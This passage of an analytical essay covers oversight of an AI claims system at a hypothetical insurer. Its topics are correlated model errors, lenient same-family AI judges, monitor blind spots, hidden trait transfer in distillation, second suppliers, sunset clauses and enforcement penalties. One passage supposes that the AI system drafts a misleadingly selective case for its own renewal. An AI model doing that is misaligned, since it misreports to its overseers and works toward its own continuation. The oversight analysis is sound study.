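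They then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had picked its interviewees at random. Some of those rejected everywhere presumably did not suit the job. The result still matters for patients, who can normally escape a bad insurer by changing to another, because changing doesn't help if every insurer's model misjudges the same rare disease.

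Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often by chance alone, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were.

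Goel and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a better model in another family. A model that checks the insurer's refusals could be similarly lenient towards a claims system that resembles it.

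Those studies used models that are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

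*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three leading models from three companies gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, because the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Google models.

Mixing strong models with weaker ones that anyone can download helped more, since the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Adding five such models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models made more mistakes. On the same questions, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

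How much the errors of different models overlap varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. For programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that gain.

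### Disagreement as an alarm

Majority voting may be the wrong way to use a second model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. However, for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer.

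The correct answer was therefore usually available, but the majority overruled it. An insurer can avoid this by asking a person whenever the answers differ. Knight and Leveson mention that railway engineers in Sweden did something similar decades ago. Two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed.

Suppose a second supplier's model decides each of the 1,000 daily refusals again without seeing the first model's answer. If it disagrees with half of the ten wrongful refusals and with 5% of the correct ones, a reviewer gets about 55 files a day, or four and a half hours of work. The reviewer doesn't see the other five wrongful refusals, because both models make the same mistake.

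The second model also needs a standard to check the first model's work against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in AI code review, a reviewer from another model family makes partly different errors but can't tell whether the code does what its owner intended unless it has a specification. At the insurer, this means giving the second model the policy and the whole file, not just the first model's summary, and testing it on claims that doctors have decided.

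### How models come to resemble one another

Developers often use distillation, which trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. Training adjusts the student to bring its answers closer to the teacher's, whether the teacher was right or wrong. A developer can filter out wrong answers in mathematics, where a program can check them. But if the teacher refuses an insurance claim because of a missing page, the refusal looks reasonable, and the student learns to do the same.

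Some traits can also pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats as well. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, so ordinary screening of the data would not have revealed it. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of retraining that uses less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is correct, other forms of retraining may carry less risk.

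This second route matters much less than the first, which needs no hidden signal. If the insurer's backup supplier distilled its model from the main supplier's, the backup may have inherited many of the same habits, and the insurer would usually have no way to know. Large developers also all train on much of the same public text, so an outdated medical guideline that appears on thousands of web pages can cause the same error in all their models.

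### Measuring independence

Since labels reveal so little, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring the independence of each pair of systems directly. The paper is about AI that writes, protects and attacks software, but the measure applies to any system and its checker:

ratio = checker's miss rate on the system's own mistakes / checker's miss rate on mistakes from another source

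A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means that the checker is unusually blind to the mistakes this system makes.

The insurer already has the data it needs to compare its monitor's miss rates on test cases and real ones. Suppose the monitor misses 20 of the 200 wrongful refusals that doctors wrote as a test, or 10%. Over about two months, reviewers who decide files without seeing the system's answer find 60 real wrongful refusals, of which the monitor missed 30, or 50%. The miss rate is 5 times as high on real cases as on the test, though with samples this size the true ratio is probably between 3 and 8.

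The doctors' invented cases may have been easier, so the insurer should match the two sets for difficulty before blaming a shared weakness. It also shouldn't choose a monitor by the ratio alone. A monitor that misses 60% of all mistakes has a perfect ratio of 1 but catches fewer real mistakes than the one that misses 50% of them. The ratio is more useful for diagnosing a shared weakness. If it is high, a monitor from a different source may do better, particularly if the present one belongs to the same model family as the claims system.

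Ghanem recommends measuring each type of fault separately and repeating the test whenever either model changes. The paper reports no experiment, and its prediction that measured overlap is a better guide to independence than a supplier's name is still untested. Ghanem also recommends checks that involve no learned model. For example, an ordinary program that looks up whether a policy covers a treatment has no training data in common with the claims system. But it can check only the rules people have written into it, and people still have to decide whether those rules are right.

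### Replacing a supplier in wartime

The insurer can replace a bad model if a second one is ready in time and lacks the fault that ruled out the first, even if the two sometimes make the same errors. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how long a replacement takes when nobody has prepared for it.

The American military had come to depend on Anthropic's Claude, which was the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before its dispute with the company, according to Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon argued that law and internal policy already restricted both uses, so a contract did not need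 to, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms linked to hostile countries. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted that contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in military work. Anthropic maintained that the law covered only work under defence contracts and that contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

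The war with Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude in it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, two weeks after the deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that everything on Maven, the targeting system, had moved "months ago". On 5 October, 220 days after the order, an official announced the end of all use. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports that, according to people familiar with the work, the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

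Accounts of the result also differ. Michael said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact. Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success, and neither gave figures for errors before and after it.

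Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on one supplier of language models, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026).

The case is an imperfect guide for an insurer, which has no classified networks and far fewer systems to change. The Pentagon could also keep using Claude in the meantime because it objected to the contract, not to errors in the model's work. If the insurer kept a drifting claims system running for 220 days while it looked for another, the system would wrongly refuse claims from 2,200 more patients. The insurer could avoid most of that delay by sending 500 claims a day to the second supplier year-round. Its staff would then know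 that the connection works, how the second model handles complicated claims and which instructions it misreads.

### Who controls a rented model

At first, the Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic's contract terms. In March, it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. In court, the company's technical control of its model became an issue too.

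On 25 September, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

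The concern about influence also applies to developers other than Anthropic. Any developer decides how to train its model, and one that runs the model for its customers can usually update or withdraw it. The Pentagon reduced its dependence on any one developer by moving to OpenAI, Google and xAI, but each of them has similar influence over its own model. The insurer depends on its supplier in the same way, but it can ask for a contract that guarantees notice of updates and the right to keep using an old version for a year. Downloading a model and running it itself would give the insurer stronger protection, because the developer couldn't change that copy, although any fault already in it would remain.

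There is also a case for letting suppliers set terms. If an AI company forbids health insurers to refuse to cover urgent treatment unless a doctor has read the file, the rule protects patients, but an insurer can escape it by switching to a supplier without such a rule. Easy switching gives more power to the customer, who may not be the person the system can harm. Whether that was good in the Pentagon's case depends on whether one trusts an elected government or a private company more to limit the military use of AI, and on how well existing law restrains the government.

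### Models that are hard to remove

Downloading a model can create a different kind of dependence. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned about American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider the models a security risk and say that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

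"Years" is a forecast, and the chairs have an interest in early action, but the Pentagon's experience makes it plausible. The Pentagon had a direct order and a deadline, and still needed more than seven months to replace a single supplier whose product it could identify. Thousands of companies would first have to find out where they use a Chinese model. An insurer that buys claims software from another firm may not know which base model is inside it. A firm that has retrained a downloaded model on its own data would have to repeat that work on a new one.

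A ban on Chinese models would also leave American firms with fewer alternatives to their own country's large suppliers, because Chinese developers make the best downloadable models. Each firm would have to measure whether those models would catch faults that American ones miss.

### What a second supplier costs

Suppose the insurer spends $300,000 a year on engineers who keep the second model connected and repeat the tests. This comes to about eight cents per claim, more than two audits a year would cost but much less than paying a person to read every refusal. The insurer may get some of that money back. If it pays its main supplier 50 cents per claim, or about $1.8 million a year, and a believable threat to leave lowers that price by 16%, the savings would cover the engineers. A second supplier also helps during an outage, so a firm has good reason to keep one even if its rivals don't.

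The insurer has less reason to pay for models that fail differently, because the benefit goes mainly to patients and the two most accurate models may make the most similar mistakes. Outsiders can confirm that the insurer has two contracts, but not that the second model is ready or differs usefully from the first. The insurer could publish when the second model last decided a full day's claims, and how both models performed on the same test files.

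If AI models' mistakes keep becoming more alike as the models improve, a second model will catch a smaller share of the first one's faults. AI agents may make switching providers cheaper by rewriting the connections between systems, but companies will also have built more of their work around the model they already use.

A more serious objection is that the competition that gives customers a choice also pushes AI developers to take risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, five bitter rivals take fewer precautions than two when none of them knows its own or the others' capabilities. If insurers can change suppliers in a day, a developer that delays a release for safety tests may lose those customers to a competitor that doesn't. Customers could reverse this pressure by refusing to buy from developers without published audits, but an insurer that did so alone would probably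 pay more for its AI than its rivals do.

However, the insurer doesn't need many suppliers. Suppose each is unavailable or unfit to use 2% of the time, about seven days a year, and a tenth of that time is due to causes that affect all suppliers at once. With two suppliers, the insurer would have no usable model about 0.23% of the time, or 20 hours a year. A third would reduce this only to 0.20%, or 18 hours, because the shared causes would remain. The second supplier therefore provides nearly all the benefit, as long as it has enough spare capacity if the first one's customers all switch to it on the same day. Encouraging a fourth or fifth developer to join the race needs a justification other than giving customers a replacement.

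## Authority that expires unless renewed

Audits, vetoes and second suppliers help only if somebody decides to act. If the insurer's managers do nothing, their system goes on deciding claims. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending the system's authority on a set date unless someone actively renews it. Such clauses usually combine the threat of automatic termination with guidelines for reviewing past performance, as McMurtry explains in *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002).

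The default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the insurer will tolerate errors in at most 5% of its refusals of complicated claims. A doctor rereads 100 of these refusals and finds seven wrong, so the true error rate is probably between 3% and 14%. That range is too wide to prove either that the system exceeds the limit or that it meets it. The system would therefore keep its authority if critics had to prove that it exceeded the limit, but lose it under a sunset clause that required managers to prove that it met the limit.

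Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, point out that an end date also gives opponents a second chance to object, which could make them more willing to accept a law. They had 1,639 American adults read proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance. Some versions had no end date, some had a fixed one, and some would expire depending on an evaluation. End dates did not raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, with no similar effect on conservatives' support for liberal laws. An insurer's board might likewise approve a delegation it would otherwise have refused, because it expects to reconsider in a year. If it can't realistically refuse renewal by then, the end date has made patients less safe.

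### Writing the clause

Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), lawmakers can continue an agency for up to 12 years at a time. Twelve years is far too long for an AI system that its supplier may replace within months. The insurer could grant authority to a named version of its model for one year, and an update would end that authority early unless auditors had cleared the new version.

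A Texas agency under review first writes an evaluation of itself. The commission must verify that evaluation, and its staff take confidential comments from the public before publishing their recommendations. The insurer's renewal file could combine an independent audit with accounts from patients and hospitals. The insurer should choose the review questions before the term begins, or managers will pick whichever measures have improved.

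It could also promise renewal whenever the system met certain targets, which would protect the people deciding from pressure. But the insurer's figures for cost, speed and satisfaction all improved while its system drifted, so it is safer to require that the system meet the targets than to renew it automatically when it does.

The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public. The public members can't help manage a business regulated by an agency under review, and a legislator who has served a full term can't serve the next one. At the insurer, the manager whose budget benefits from refusals should not decide on renewal. That decision could go to a panel of doctors, directors and patients' representatives, or to the state's insurance regulator.

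An abolished Texas agency can keep its full powers for up to a year while it winds up its business. If the insurer's system kept its full powers for a year after its authority expired, it could wrongly refuse another 3,650 patients. But stopping the system immediately would leave 10,000 claims a day undecided, so the insurer could withdraw the system's authority in steps. On the expiry date, the system could lose the power to refuse claims but keep the power to pay them, which would send about 1,000 claims a day to ten reviewers. After 60 days without renewal, people would take over all complicated claims, and after 120 days the system could only make recommendations.

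Like a one-way veto, these steps would be unsafe on a power grid, whose operator would need a fallback ready on the expiry date.

### How often to review

The formula for the timing of audits also applies to renewal reviews. If reviews take place every *T* months and each has a probability *d* of catching drift that already exists, the drift lasts on average

*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) months

| Time between reviews | Chance that each catches the drift | Average length of drift | Patients wrongly refused, at ten a day |
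|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 18 months | 5,500 |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months | 2,700 |
| 6 months | 29% | 17.5 months | 5,300 |
| 6 months | 25% | 21 months | 6,400 |
| 12 years | 50% | 18 years | 65,700 |

Half-yearly reviews halve the harm if each is as thorough as a yearly one. But an insurer that doubles the number of reviews without adding staff will make each one less thorough. If it splits the work of a yearly review, which misses drift 50% of the time, into two independent halves, each half catches drift 29% of the time. The chance of missing it twice in a row is still 50%, and the average length of drift barely changes. In practice, every review also takes time to set up, so each one's chance of catching drift could easily fall to 25%, and drift would then last three months longer on average than under yearly reviews.

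This calculation assumes that reviewers who catch the drift also refuse renewal. If they refuse only half the time, each yearly review has a 25% chance of stopping the drift, which then lasts 42 months on average instead of 18. An insurer that wants drift corrected sooner may therefore gain more by making refusal easier than by reviewing more often.

### Fifty years of sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states eventually had one. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) reports that these laws had ended 325 government bodies by January 1989. Florida ended 90 agencies but created 104 new ones. States terminated about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, and most of those terminated in Texas were minor, according to *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*

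The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, including repeat reviews of some agencies. Its *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 42 agencies and programmes that the state abolished outright, about one for every 14 reviews. The state abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their functions. Reviews more often led to reform; lawmakers have enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. These are the commission's own figures, and they can't show which reforms would have happened anyway.

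Authority over a function can end while the function continues. Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical parts of its work. In 2025, lawmakers declined to pass the bill that would have continued the commission, and gave the lottery to the state's licensing department. They also set a new end date of 1 September 2029 for the lottery programme. The insurer could likewise refuse to renew one model's authority and give the claims to another model or to its staff.

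Twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by about 1990. Nearly all of them had legislatures with little capacity to do the reviews, for example because their members were part-time and had few professional staff. A claims panel that meets for one afternoon a year would have the same problem.

It is harder to establish whether the laws improve government. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2016) compared all 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, which does not necessarily make regulation better. One study of Israel's parliament found that most temporary laws expired, contrary to the common belief that lawmakers nearly always extend them. But *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that the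 evidence challenged the supposed link between such laws and better regulation.

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt of about 60 years of state data. On average, income per person was about 27% higher within ten years of a state adopting sunset provisions. That is implausibly large for a review procedure, and the effect shrank when the researchers left out states without good comparisons. The finding that gains tapered off after about five years is more believable. The institute attributes this to early reviews removing the obvious cases before agencies learned how to survive the process.

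The insurer's reviews could become routine in the same way. Suppose the first review after drift begins has a 50% chance of catching it, but the chance halves with each later review as reviewers grow used to the system's new behaviour. Then there is a 29% chance that no review ever catches the drift, however many the insurer holds. Changing the reviewers would help prevent this, as would the varied tests and fixed baseline that audits also need.

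### A surveillance power that expired and kept running

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also sweep up some Americans' messages, which officials can search without a warrant. Congress repeatedly renewed the power, and in 2024 extended it for two years with 56 changes. As the next deadline approached, supporters and critics disagreed about what the figures showed about those changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*.

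After two short extensions in spring 2026, a three-year renewal of Section 702 seemed possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while Pulte was Trump's pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June, largely because of the dispute over his appointment and not because a review had found fault with the programme.

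The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals stay in force until they run out, and in March a court had reportedly approved the programme for a year. Similarly, when Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020, the FBI could still use it to obtain business records in cases that had begun before the deadline.

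Supporters of Section 702 had warned that surveillance would "go dark" in June, according to *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* by the Brennan Center, which wants stricter limits on the power. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act a month after the lapse. In November, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The power was still unrenewed in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

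The grace period kept an unrelated dispute from suddenly stopping the programme, but it removed most of the pressure to settle the argument about warrants. The court's approval expires on 17 March 2027, and agencies will then generally need a separate court order for each target. This resembles the insurer's first step on expiry, which stops the system from refusing a claim without a person's decision.

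Some lawmakers want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. Critics object that members could not then vote separately on a warrant requirement. Officials are also pressing for renewal before January, when a new Congress takes over and may impose stricter limits, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). The insurer's managers could likewise put the system's renewal into the company's yearly budget, so the rules should require a separate vote on renewal.

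### What administrative law adds

A sunset clause forces a decision but sets no criteria for it. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on administrative law, the rules for government agencies, to suggest limits on AI systems that take on governing tasks. The comparison is useful because agencies know more about their subjects than the lawmakers and judges who oversee them, and may pursue their own aims. Caputo thinks relying on a more expert body can still be sensible if the limits and procedures are good enough.

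The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power the US Congress can delegate to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people might keep some decisions, such as designing rules for autonomous military AI, for themselves or closely direct how AI makes them. At the insurer, "decide whether the policy covers each claim" is a reasonably clear grant of authority, whereas "manage the cost of claims" would permit almost any refusal.

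An agency's power also depends on who interprets its limits. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. By the same reasoning, the insurer's system should not decide which claims fall outside its authority.

Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision was right, so in "hard look" review they check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave reasons for its decision. Agencies must give their true reasons, not justifications they made up afterwards. Caputo wants AI systems to meet similar requirements and to consider comments from the public, who may know things that the experts don't.

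The renewal panel could check the system's stated reasons for refusing claims with an experiment that no court can run on an agency. The panel could take 200 refusals that cite a missing page, supply the page and have the system decide each claim again. If the system still refused 80 of them, the missing page was not the deciding reason in those cases. This test is more reliable than reading the system's explanation. Caputo hoped that reading AI models' reasoning might reveal more than people can learn about human agencies, but recent models write down less of their reasoning.

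Caputo gives three examples of tasks that people might delegate to AI systems. A system could propose how capable a model must be before its developer has to test it thoroughly, and a person would accept or reject the proposal. It could assign staff to look for dangerous behaviour in models, with human approval for large shifts. It could also ration computing power among users, which might require procedures like those for distributing public benefits. Caputo calls the framework preliminary, and it does not include end dates for delegated authority.

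There seem to be few real examples of end dates on an AI system's authority, at least for whole functions. In the Tencent example in Singapore's guidance, a coding agent's permission to change files expires at the end of each session, which is a small-scale sunset clause. Texas now requires its sunset reviewers to assess how an agency uses and oversees AI, but only when the agency comes up for review, which may be 12 years away. By contrast, the EU's AI Act exempts private companies' high-risk systems that are already in use by the deadline until their design changes significantly. Supplier contracts have end dates, but these usually prompt a discussion of price and service, and many contracts renew automatically.

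### Renewal when the system seems indispensable

An end date is a weak threat when everyone knows lawmakers can't let the authority lapse. In 2009, Texas lawmakers failed to pass the bill to continue the state's transportation department. They needed a short special session to keep it, according to the Texas Comptroller. Supporters of Section 702 had a similar argument against letting it lapse, since the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

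Suppose the insurer has no fallback, and a lapse would cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Another year of drift would cost it only $5 million, because most of the harm falls on patients. The managers would then renew the system's authority even if they were certain it had drifted. If a tested fallback reduced the cost of a lapse to $1 million, they would save money by refusing renewal whenever the chance of drift was above 20%.

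The insurer should therefore make a recent, successful fallback drill a condition of renewal. This gives managers who want to keep the AI system a reason to keep staff who could replace it. Managers might respond by making the drill easy, so the regulator should choose the date and the claims used. If the fallback has already decayed, the rule could end the system's authority when nobody can take over, so a failed drill should first lead to a short extension with narrower authority while the insurer rebuilds its fallback. The rule should allow only one extension, or managers could keep asking for another.

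Staggered terms make refusing renewal even less disruptive. If the insurer divided its claims into twelve groups of similar size and difficulty, with authority over one group ending each month, a lapse would affect about 830 claims a day. At five minutes per claim, nine reviewers could decide these, while all the claims together would require 104. The Archbridge Institute also recommends staggering reviews to keep up the pressure of the early ones. Since one fault may affect several groups, drift in any group should prompt earlier reviews of the rest.

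The insurer's system may also write the case for its own renewal, since it has the data and will write a draft faster and better than the staff could. The draft could mislead without stating anything false, for example by reporting falling costs and rising satisfaction but leaving out the patients with rare diseases.

Human institutions have a similar problem. FBI director Kash Patel told lawmakers that over 99% of his agency's searches of Section 702 data complied with the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece by a critic, replies that agencies had run some searches through filtering tools without logging them. Auditors could not examine those searches, and a compliance rate would not count them. The court ruling on this practice remains secret, so outsiders can't tell how many searches went unlogged.

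The insurer can take the evidence for renewal from the systems that send letters and payments, and pay a separate team to write the case against renewal. The team matters because the system's supporters are better placed to argue for renewal than the patients it harmed are to argue against it. Underhill and Ayres note that people who come to rely on a law tend to join the effort to renew it. Hospitals that have connected their billing systems, customers who like quick answers and the company that supplies the model would have reason to support the claims system. The patients it wrongly refused don't know one another, and many don't know that the refusal was wrong.

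### End dates in a competitive market

A sunset clause is cheap if the insurer already pays for audits and drills. A panel and its staff might cost another $100,000 a year, or about three cents per claim. Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because a hospital may hesitate to connect its systems to a claims process that could change next year, and a model supplier may charge more for a short contract. The insurer can limit this uncertainty by promising to keep deciding and paying claims under the same policy, whether a person or an AI system decides them.

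Customers and competitors can see a published end date, but they can't easily tell whether a renewal was serious or a formality. Ten renewals in a row may mean that the system works well or that nobody checked it. A regulator could test the panel, as it could test auditors, by secretly giving it a faulty version to judge. The timing formula depends on the chance that the panel both catches drift and acts on it, and many such tests would also measure that chance.

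An insurer can adopt an end date on its own, but its board can then postpone or abandon that date when a rival cuts its premiums. The end date binds the insurer more firmly if it is written into a regulator's licence or into contracts with large employers that buy health cover from the insurer.

Better auditing agents could make reviews more thorough, but refusing to renew an AI system's authority could become harder as staff lose practice and the system gets better at arguing for itself. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* identifies Tennessee as the clearest success among states that put end dates on individual rules. Administrative rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. A yearly vote on an AI system's authority is more useful if the voters have recently seen someone else do the system's job.

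## Rules that bind competitors alike

A board that sets an end date for its AI system can also cancel that date. In the game between two insurers, a firm gains 4 million a year by dropping its checks on refusals, whatever its rival does. The checks will last only if somebody outside the firm makes dropping them cost the firm more than it gains.

### How large a penalty has to be

A regulator could fine any insurer that drops its checks. The fine deters a firm that cares only about its average profit if

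chance of being caught × fine > 4

If a firm that drops its checks has a 50% chance each year of being caught and fined 10 million, dropping them costs it 5 million a year on average. When its rival keeps its checks, the firm now earns 10 million by keeping its own and 9 million by dropping them. When its rival drops its checks, the firm earns 4 million by keeping its own and 3 million by dropping them. Both firms therefore keep their checks and earn 10 million each, 2 million more than either earned without the rule.

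| Chance of being caught each year | Fine must exceed | Years of profit, at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 million | 0.5 |
| 50% | 8 million | 0.8 |
| 10% | 40 million | 4 |
| 1% | 400 million | 40 |

A company worth 100 million can't lose more than that, so no fine will deter it if its chance of being caught is below 4%. The manager who dropped the checks may also have left by the time the fine arrives.

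This is why safeguards that can lapse without anyone noticing are hard to enforce. An inspector who reads approval logs will rarely discover that reviewers sign refusals without opening the files. If inspections uncover this once in 50 years, the fine has to exceed 200 million. If the regulator instead plants known errors among the files of half the insurers each year, and the test almost always exposes reviewers who approve everything, a fine of 8 million is enough.

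The test must also clear firms that keep their checks. If it catches 50% of offenders but wrongly fines 30% of careful firms, only the 20-percentage-point difference deters firms from dropping their checks. The fine then has to exceed 20 million, and careful firms lose an average of 6 million a year to mistaken fines.

### Law, lawsuits, contracts, standards and treaties

Within one country, a legal duty covers the most competitors, because it also binds newcomers with no reputation to lose. But the duty has to be written to fit the systems it is meant to cover, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover the insurer's claims system at all. Enforcement also requires money to pay inspectors. The American government's centre for testing advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's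 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Australia's plans show how detecting incidents can conflict with punishing companies for them. On 10 November 2026 its government proposed mandatory standards for frontier AI companies (those developing the most advanced models), with independent evaluation, prompt incident reports and a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report. Regulators could still punish a company for what they found out independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide incidents, but some that reported them would escape a fine.

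Lawsuits can penalize firms without an inspector. The insurers' game already includes some lawsuits, so additional ones would have to cost a firm another $4 million a year to change its choice. If the firm's checks would have prevented ten wrongful refusals a day, or 3,650 a year, and courts award $20,000 on average, another 200 patients a year would have to win. That is about one in 18 of the patients wrongly refused, which is a lot when many of them are very ill or don't know that the refusal was wrong. If only one in a hundred wins, the average award would have to be about $110,000.

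A large customer can require the checks by contract. An employer whose business earns the insurer 5 million a year could threaten to leave if the insurer drops the checks, but the threat works only if the employer has a more than 80% chance of finding out. Buyers can also push for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it insisted on "all lawful purposes" in its contract with Anthropic.

An industry standard lets competitors share the work of deciding what good checks look like, and can make it easier to see who has dropped them. Breaking one usually carries no fine. Britain's AI Security Institute has been drawing up shared technical practices for AI developers, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not aim to mandate them. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking it. For this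 reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks some useful forms of coordination need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies can start without an antitrust exemption or a new law, as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports.

Countries face the same choice as the insurers, but have no regulator above them. Each can inspect another only as far as the other allows, and can punish it mainly by withholding trade or cooperation. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which dismissed an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".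 The two governments have still agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A country acting alone can also bind foreign companies that want its customers, as Australia's standards would.

### Restraint without a rule

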